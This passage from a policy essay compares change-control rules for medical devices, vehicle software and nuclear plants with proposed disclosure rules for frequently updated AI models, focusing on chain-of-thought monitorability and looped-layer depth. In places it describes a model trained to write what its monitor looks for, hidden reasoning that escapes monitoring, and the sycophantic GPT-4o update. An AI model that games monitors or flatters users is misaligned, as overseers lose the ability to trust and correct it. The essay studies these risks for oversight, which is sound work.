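If a software update affects a vehicle's approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority before releasing it. Otherwise the manufacturer can release the update, but it still has to record the update's purpose, the systems it could affect, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. These rules apply to updates that a garage installs as well as those that arrive over the air. The manufacturer must also tell the vehicle's user what each update is for and which functions it changes.

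If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This protects a driver whose car loses power during an update, but not one whose update installs correctly and then makes the car behave worse. The second case is closer to what happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

Most of the published criticism concerns administration. In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) pointed out that a manufacturer may get approval for an update and still face national laws that don't provide for such changes to cars already on the road. He called for countries to harmonise those laws. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes a question about when a manufacturer must assign an RXSWIN. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) shows that a UN working group was still discussing how to apply these numbers this spring.

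None of this shows whether the regulation has prevented faulty updates. The regulation also relies on the manufacturer to judge honestly whether an update affects the approval. A manufacturer that lied about an update's purpose, as Volkswagen did in 2014, would at least leave a false record that officials could use against it later.

### Nuclear plants: eight questions for the operator

An American nuclear plant's licence is based on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents engineers have considered, and the calculations showing that the plant could withstand them. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets the operator change the plant or its procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if two conditions hold. The change must not require an amendment to the technical specifications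 in the licence, and the operator must be able to answer no to eight questions.

Four of the questions are about known risks. The operator must consider whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident covered in the report, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two more are about whether the change could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result. Another is whether it would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material.

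The last question is whether the operator would depart from the method of evaluation in the safety report. Without this question, an operator could make a risky change look safe by switching to a more favourable calculation. An AI developer could do something similar by replacing the monitor that scores its model.

The NRC accepts industry guidance that defines "minimal" more exactly. For example, an increase in the radiation dose from an accident is broadly minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit. If the limit is 25 units and the calculated dose is 5, the operator can make a change that raises the dose to 7. The gap is then 18, so the next change can add at most 1.8. After ten such changes, the dose could reach about 18, still below the limit, without the operator ever asking for approval because of the dose increases.

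The operator must write down why each change didn't need approval. It keeps records of plant changes until the licence ends and of procedure changes for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of the changes with a summary of each evaluation. The NRC can inspect the full evaluations, but it usually sees the summaries only after the operator has made the changes.

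This system failed to prevent an expensive mistake at the San Onofre plant in California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, installed new steam generators in 2010 and 2011. They had more tubes and different supports than the old ones, but Edison concluded under section 50.59 that the new design didn't need prior approval. In January 2012, a tube leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of others. The tubes wore because a computer model had badly underestimated the speed of the steam flowing past them. Edison closed the plant for good in 2013.

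The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency had missed an opportunity to question Edison's evaluation during a 2009 inspection. NRC officials still disagreed about whether Edison should have asked for approval. The case shows that an operator can answer all eight questions, keep the required records and still be wrong about a major change. Requiring prior approval might not have saved the plant, because a full review might also have missed the faulty model.

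The industry and NRC staff disagreed about the criteria long before San Onofre. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997) identified areas where the industry's practice differed from what NRC staff expected. The commission rewrote the criteria in 1999 because operators had applied the old ones inconsistently.

The NRC now thinks the rewritten criteria are too strict in some respects. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, argues that the question about methods discourages operators from adopting more accurate computer models, because they may need a licence amendment to use them. The NRC would instead approve an operator's process for checking its models and let the operator change models within that process. Operators could also use calculated probabilities of serious accidents to show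 that an increase in risk is minimal. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the commission hoped to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The complaint about better models is reasonable, but the proposal isn't strong evidence that operators can safely have more freedom, because it follows a presidential order to reform the NRC and speed up licensing. Such a system also needs inspectors who can recognise a bad evaluation. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency has been losing staff faster than usual. One of its commissioners told Congress that the most experienced staff were leaving.

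### What triggers a new approval

| | Medical devices (FDA) | Vehicles (Regulation 156) | Nuclear plants (section 50.59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significant change that is outside the plan or fails its tests | An update that affects the vehicle's approval | A change to the technical specifications, or a yes to any of eight questions |
| Prior approval | Once for all the changes in the plan | For the update process, and then for each update that affects approval | Only for changes that meet the trigger |
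| Records | Manufacturer documents each change and should describe it in the labelling | Manufacturer records the purpose, effects and testing of each update | Operator writes an evaluation of each change and sends summaries at least every 24 months |
| Rollback | No general duty in section 515C; a plan can include a procedure | Previous version or a safe state after a failed installation | No duty in section 50.59 |

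All three triggers are more specific than the phrase "substantially modified" in American state AI laws, which leaves each large developer to decide what counts. They also depend on what the company compares the new version with. FDA recommends comparing each modified device with the original, unmodified one. A nuclear operator compares each change with the safety report as it stands after earlier changes, including those it made without approval. Small changes can therefore add up under section 50.59, whereas an FDA plan is meant to catch that buildup.

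Rollback is the weakest part of all three, partly because changes to physical products are hard to reverse. Edison, for example, could not easily have reinstalled the old steam generators. An AI developer can store old weights cheaply and restore them within about a day, so a rule for AI could reasonably require more.

### A model that changes every week

In the earlier example, a model at first refuses 98 per cent of harmful test requests, and its refusal rate falls by 0.2 percentage points with each update. Suppose the developer trains it on users' ratings and releases new weights weekly instead of daily.

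Under a system like FDA's, the developer would submit a plan before release that described the weekly training, and would promise, for example, that the refusal rate would never fall below 97 per cent. The first five updates would bring the rate down to exactly 97 per cent. The sixth would take it below that limit, and the developer would have to fix the update or apply for approval. If the developer decided in the third week to also reward longer conversations, it would have to apply even if the model passed every test, because that reward wasn't in the plan. The new reward in the GPT-4o update would have needed approval for the same reason, unless OpenAI had listed it in advance.

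A system like Regulation 156 would start with an audit of how the developer trains, tests and releases updates. The developer would then have to decide each week whether the old test results still covered the model. On a strict reading they never would, because training may have changed every weight, so the developer would need 52 approvals a year. On a looser reading, it would need none as long as the scores stayed above the required level. A carmaker can avoid this dilemma because the radio software is separate from the steering software. A language model uses the same weights to write a poem and to refuse to help with a weapon, so the developer couldn't give the safety-relevant part its own number.

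If the developer followed a version of section 50.59, it would write an evaluation each week comparing the new weights with the previous week's. It might well call a 0.2-point drop in the refusal rate minimal every time. It could then release 104 updates before its first two-year summary was due, by which time the rate would have fallen to 77.2 per cent. Under the question about methods, it would at least need approval to switch to an easier set of test requests. The questions about new kinds of failure would help only if someone at the company could foresee the failure.

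The paperwork for weekly updates would be manageable. If each evaluation took an engineer two days, a year's evaluations would take 104 working days. If a model changed every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did at its fastest, evaluating every update would take about 3,500 working days a year, which would require about 16 full-time engineers. At that speed, only a plan with automated tests looks practical.

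### What does not carry over to AI models

Medical devices, cars and reactors all have a defined use. Caption Guidance, for example, helps people take pictures of the heart, so cardiologists can tell whether a new version still does its job. FDA also expects planned changes to keep a device within its intended use. People ask a general-purpose model, by contrast, to write software, discuss an illness and plan a holiday. Its developer could promise minimum scores on some tests, but those tests would cover only a small part of what people do with the model.

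The other systems also begin with a version that an official has approved. The operator of a nuclear plant can judge whether a change causes "more than a minimal increase" in risk because the NRC has already accepted a safety report with figures in it. No American authority has accepted a level of risk for Astra or any other frontier model. In Europe, a Model Report could serve as a baseline, but the developer writes it and doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model. Comparing every update with the last fully evaluated version would show how much the model had changed, but not whether that version was safe enough.

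Nuclear operators can also draw on decades of experience with similar reactors when they list what might go wrong. In its July proposal, the NRC acknowledges that developers of new reactor designs often lack such data, and that some plan to build test reactors to collect it. AI developers are in a similar position. In a written evaluation of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have answered every question about known failures correctly and still missed the sycophancy.

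## What are the objections, and how could a rule answer them?

Companies have already raised some objections to AI disclosure rules in court. Careful drafting can answer most objections about secrecy and free speech, but it does much less to answer the objection that disclosure won't change what companies build.

### Trade secrets

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the secrecy objection most forcefully. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI sued in December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing it. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, xAI compares its secrets to the formula for Coca-Cola,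 while the law's supporters compare the summary to an ingredient label.

The objection may be even stronger for a model's architecture. If a looped design needs half the computing power of an ordinary one, a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models could save $500 million, but it would keep that advantage only until rivals copied the design. The company also could not make a published design secret again, even if it later won its case.

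Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, reply that food, drug and car companies made similar complaints about disclosure laws that later made their products safer. That is a reason to be sceptical of xAI's complaint, but some of those companies may have had real secrets to protect.

A better reply comes from the drug industry. A drug company often buys an ingredient from a supplier that wants to keep its manufacturing process secret. The supplier can send the details straight to FDA in a drug master file. It authorises FDA to consult the file when reviewing the drug company's application, and gives the drug company a copy of the authorisation letter but not the file. If FDA finds a problem, it tells the supplier what is wrong and the drug company only that a problem exists. The supplier must tell FDA about any changes to the file and notify every company that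 relies on it.

An AI developer could file the number of layers and passes in the same way. A bank that built a product on the model could cite that filing in its own safety assessment without learning how the model works.

This answers most of the objection, but FDA doesn't approve master files, and it reviews one only when an application refers to it. American AI developers don't apply for permission to release a model, so a rule would need another trigger for review, such as a large increase in depth. Otherwise the file might never be read. The regulator would also need engineers who could understand the files. It would need very good security too, because a database of every developer's designs would attract spies. Inspecting the most sensitive details on the developer's premises may be safer.

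American courts have so far been unsympathetic to broad claims of secrecy. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case continues. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). He criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). A developer could probably describe a particular arrangement of looped layers more precisely.

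Companies also argue that when a government publishes a trade secret, it takes their property and must pay for it. Oregon requires drugmakers to report costs and revenues, and the state can publish even trade secrets if that is in the public interest. Inverse Condemnation, a legal blog, notes that Oregon has never published one. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed an earlier ruling against the law.

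The drugmakers' association has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Among other questions, it asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*. AI developers face much lighter regulation than drugmakers, so they might have a stronger claim to compensation. A rule that kept the file confidential from the start would largely avoid the dispute.

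### Helping rivals copy a design

A disclosure can help competitors even if it contains no engineering details. Researchers have published many small looped models, but a filing could confirm that a leading company had made the design work at full scale. Rivals might then invest in it sooner. A September column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, argued that OpenAI had started a more dangerous race with Astra's reported design. On that view, a rule meant to protect readable reasoning could lead developers to abandon it sooner.

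But rivals heard about Astra's design without any rule, from a leak two days before the release. A rule could also require a company to file with the regulator when it starts using a model internally, and to publish a shorter version on release day. The company would keep its lead during the months between. To reveal less, the company could publish the model's depth only as a multiple of a public model's depth.

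This reply is only partly convincing. If depth suddenly doubled, rivals would try to guess why, and a regulator can't publish a warning about a new design without revealing that it exists.

### Pressure to tidy the reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading developers, declines to recommend that companies publish raw chains of thought because it worries that public exposure would push companies to "sanitize" the text. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning partly for the same reason, according to Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*.

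DeepSeek shows users R1's full reasoning, and one of the graders in R1's training scored that reasoning for harmlessness. The Forum wants to keep these two practices separate. DeepSeek is only one company, and it may have graded the reasoning for reasons unrelated to showing it to users, but the worry that disclosure encourages such grading is plausible.

A disclosure rule doesn't have to make developers publish a model's reasoning. A developer could report the number of passes through a layer, for example, without revealing anything the model wrote. When outsiders need the text, Asimov Addendum suggests graduated access, with full reasoning for safety researchers and for businesses that use a model in critical work. Giving businesses access seems a mistake, since text that thousands of customers can read is nearly public, and large customers are well placed to complain about what they see.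 A few evaluators working in confidence would put less pressure on the developer.

Companies would still feel some pressure to tidy the chain of thought, because an evaluator's published conclusions can embarrass them too. The rule can counter this by requiring developers to report whether any grader read the chain of thought, so a company that used grading to tidy it would have to admit this or lie. Developers should also report what the grader rewarded, because the Forum accepts that grading is sometimes acceptable. Its example is process supervision, which rewards a model for individual steps of its reasoning and may improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability.

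The Forum's objection is therefore a good reason to keep raw reasoning out of public filings, but it gives little reason to oppose disclosing design facts.

### Metrics that become targets

A measure often becomes less reliable once people have a reason to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Davies and Bearman avoided prescribing particular tests partly for this reason. The danger is greatest for monitorability scores, because a company could raise its score by training the model to write what the monitor looks for, which would make the model harder to monitor.

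Restaurant hygiene grades show how this can happen. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. The grades were easy to read but no longer helped diners choose.

Design facts are harder to manipulate. A developer that wants to report fewer passes has to run fewer, and the model then has less room for hidden reasoning. But a company could still increase hidden reasoning in ways that depth doesn't measure, so a regulator should also look at the model's scores without chain of thought.

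Companies could also stay just below a threshold. If a company had to explain any model with twice the depth of its predecessor, it might stop at 1.9 times. Unlike an inflated hygiene grade, this would be a real restraint, but the company could repeat the step. After three such models, depth would be 6.9 times the original, and the company would never have had to explain anything. The threshold should therefore be measured against a fixed public model.

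These precautions deal with most of the problem for design facts. Test scores remain vulnerable, so a rule should not attach rewards or penalties to them and should replace the tests regularly.

### Definitions that go out of date

Redwood Research published a stricter definition of opaque serial depth two months after proposing that companies report it. A legislature that wrote either definition into law might take years to correct it.

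Burtell and Mahmood (2026), in *AI Transparency*, a brief for the conservative America First Policy Institute, argue that transparency rules suffer less from this problem than other regulation because regulators don't have to specify technical solutions that may be obsolete before they take effect. That is true, but a disclosure rule still has to specify what companies must report.

The law could define features by what they do, as the US emissions rule does, and the regulator could keep the calculation method in an annex and revise it every year. The form could end with an open-ended question about anything else that makes the model's reasoning or memory harder to read.

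An open-ended question creates legal risk. In its lawsuit, for example, xAI argued that AB 2013 was unconstitutionally vague because it didn't define "dataset" and its list of topics was not exhaustive. Judge Bernal was unconvinced at this stage, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He wrote that the law gives a precise list of information and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. A form with definite fields and one open-ended question would probably be clear enough too, especially if developers were penalized for an incomplete answer to that question only when they knowingly left something out.

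Revising the rule every year can limit how long it stays wrong after someone notices a problem, but it can't help with a design that nobody has reported or imagined.

### Free speech

The First Amendment restricts the US government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome of a case can depend on which of three tests a court applies:

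- Strict scrutiny is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government has to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely succeeds.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The easiest test, from a 1985 case called *Zauderer*, allows the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial statements about a product or service, unless the duty is unjustified or too burdensome.

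xAI argues for strict scrutiny of AB 2013. Bernal decided that the law probably concerns commercial speech, since the summaries help people choose between models, and applied the intermediate test. He refused to block the law but wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. In its appeal, summarised in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI says that California had asserted only an interest in satisfying "consumer curiosity", which is not enough to justify the law. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for stronger speech rights, supports California on this question. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, it argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about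 commercial products.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they had not published a decision by 28 November. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also affect SB 53.

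Nine days before the hearing, the same court issued a climate disclosure ruling that gives the best indication of what an AI rule could require. California wanted large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions, the emissions of their suppliers and customers, and their financial risks from climate change. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that the court let the first requirement proceed because it concerns facts about a company's own operations. The court found the other two likely unconstitutional because emissions by independent companies were too remote from the reporting company's own business, and the risk reports required predictions and subjective judgments.

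| What California asked companies to report | Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Closest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Their own emissions and those from energy they buy | May proceed | Number of passes, frequency of weight updates, whether a grader read the chain of thought |
| Emissions of suppliers and customers | Likely unconstitutional | How another company trained a model that supplied training data |
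| Financial risks from climate change | Likely unconstitutional | How hard the next model will be to monitor |

The comparison in the last column is only an analogy, but it suggests that rules requiring design facts are easier to defend. The most vulnerable parts of an AI transparency law would be those that ask a company to publish its opinion of its own risks, as SB 53 does by requiring summaries of catastrophic risk assessments. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts and connect them to the product.

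Internal prototypes are a harder case. Nobody can buy them, so a developer could argue that facts about them aren't commercial speech. Sending those facts to the regulator in confidence would be safer, although reports to a government agency can also raise free-speech questions. Oregon requires drugmakers to report to the state, and the Ninth Circuit still applied the intermediate test before upholding that law, according to FindLaw.

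Factual fields would probably survive in the Ninth Circuit under current law. That could change, because the climate ruling decided only whether California could enforce the laws during the lawsuit. One of the three judges would have blocked even the reports on companies' own emissions. In June, the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's view of the Oregon case. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, takes this as a sign that the Court may hear the case. An AI law should therefore make each field work without the others, so that a court could strike one and leave the rest. These First Amendment limits don't apply to EU law.

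### Does disclosure change what companies do?

A company could fill in every field truthfully and keep building models that nobody can monitor. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil of Harvard's Transparency Policy Project examined when public reporting changes behaviour. In the cycle they describe, people notice the information, understand it and use it in a decision, and the company sees their response and changes what it does. The policy fails if any step is missing, and it works best when the information reaches people when and where they decide.

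American factories have had to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, though the reporting requirement doesn't limit those releases. Reported releases fell by nearly half in the first decade or so. Economists Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that companies whose share prices fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. But some of the decline reflected changes in who had to report rather than lower releases. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that up to 40 per cent of the apparent fall in Massachusetts might have come from factories dropping below the reporting threshold.

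Restaurant grades should be an easier case, because diners see them at the door. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores had risen and hospital admissions for food-related illness had fallen by about 20 per cent. Ho and two colleagues re-examined this result in 2019 and found no good evidence that grading had reduced illness. They attributed the apparent benefit to a salmonella outbreak that had affected southern California at around the same time.

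Hardly anyone will check a model's opaque depth before using it for everyday tasks. Large business customers, insurers and officials are the most likely to use the information. Burtell and Mahmood add that it could matter in court, where a plaintiff could use published practices to show that a company fell below industry standards. That could give companies a reason to take care, but only after someone has suffered harm and sued. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra received far more attention than most filings would, and the company still released the model.

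The objection therefore largely stands. Disclosure can embarrass a company into dropping a design that brings little benefit, but it is unlikely to make the company give up a large advantage. It can still help evaluators and officials judge risk, even if the developer changes nothing.

### If readable reasoning costs more

Delaney and colleagues consider domestic policy, international agreements and voluntary agreements between companies as ways to preserve readable reasoning. The right choice depends on how the monitorability tax compares with the benefit to society.

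A voluntary agreement might hold if readable reasoning adds 2 per cent to a company's computing bill. If it triples the bill, a company that keeps its promise could soon lose its customers to one that doesn't. A national law could bind every company in the country, for example by capping depth or requiring proof that monitors still work above a certain depth. But if complying tripled computing bills, foreign developers would have a large advantage that only an international agreement could remove.

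Nobody outside the companies knows how much performance is lost by keeping a model's reasoning readable. Under a disclosure rule, governments could ask developers, in confidence, how a new design compares with the best readable alternative at the same cost. The rule would not limit what developers build, but it would give governments better evidence for deciding whether to set limits.

Delaney and colleagues also want outside researchers to develop ways to monitor and control new architectures in case efforts to preserve the existing ones fail. Researchers could start sooner if public filings showed which designs companies were adopting.

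### An invented filing

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion builds the 60-layer model from the earlier examples, in which 20 layers run four times. Staff begin using the model regularly on 1 March 2027. The company releases it on 3 May and plans to update its weights every week from 7 June.

An invented rule sets these deadlines:

| Date in 2027 | What the developer must send |
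|---|---|
| 15 March | Confidential notice of the new depth, ten working days after regular internal use begins |
| 3 May | Full filing, on the day of release |
| 24 May | Notice of weekly updates, two weeks before the first one |
| 15 July | Log of the four updates in June, then a log every month |

By Redwood Research's approximate formula, the model is about 1.9 times as deep as Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The company's previous model had 60 layers and no loops, so it was about as deep as Gemma. The new model still performs well when the 20 layers run ten times, for a total of 240 layers, or about 3.9 times Gemma's depth.

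After the notice of 24 May, the filing contains:

| Field | Public | Regulator, in confidence | Evaluator's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in normal use | 1.9 times Gemma 3 27B; previous model about 1.0 | 60 layers, 20 of which run four times | Separate interviews with engineers |
| Greatest working depth | 3.9 times; company can change depth after release | Up to ten passes | Test runs with one, four and ten passes |
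| Reasoning passed on as internal numbers | None after a token is written | Description of the design | Inspection of the model's settings |
| Graders that read the chain of thought | One, by mistake, in 0.3% of training episodes | When it happened and what the grader rewarded | Random sample of grader inputs |
| Memory | Text notes, kept for 90 days | Who can read or change the notes | Inspection of stored notes |
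| Weight updates | Weekly from 7 June; one version for all customers | Fingerprint of each version | Fingerprints from randomly chosen servers |
| Data and rewards for updates | Users' ratings and corrections | Amount of data and exact rewards | Inspection of training settings |
| Tests before each update | Names of tests that can block release; refusal rate must stay at or above 97% | All results, including failed attempts | Full evaluation every three months |
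| Time to reverse an update | Six hours | Record of the last rehearsal | Observed rehearsal |

The public version suggests that the model loops its layers, because a company can't easily change the depth of an ordinary model after release. The company might ask to withhold the field that suggests this. The regulator should probably refuse, since looping is already a well-known technique and this is the fact Greenblatt most wanted to know about Astra. The exact arrangement, including the number of layers and passes, would help a rival more and remains confidential.

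An executive signs the filing after the engineers responsible have confirmed each entry in writing. The maximum fine for a knowingly false entry is the same as the EU's maximum for providers of general-purpose models, which is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, that is $300 million. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected fine is up to $30 million, compared with $100,000 under SB 53. The executive is also personally liable for signing an entry they know to be false.

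Suppose the company states that it can't change the model's depth, but the evaluator finds that performance improves with ten passes. If internal messages show that engineers had already discovered this and told the executive, the full penalty applies. If nobody at the company had tried it, the company has ten working days to correct the entry and pays nothing. The same protection covers the grading error, so if the company later finds that the grader read the reasoning in 2 per cent of episodes instead of 0.3 per cent, it has good reason to report the higher figure promptly.

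If the refusal rate fell as it did in the earlier example, the company would have to withhold the sixth weekly update, due on 12 July, and record the failure in its log.

In August, the company decides to run the looped layers six times instead of four. The weights and the model's name stay the same, so the change would not appear in a log of weight updates. But each token would pass through 160 layers, about 2.6 times Gemma's depth. The company must correct the filing before it makes the change.
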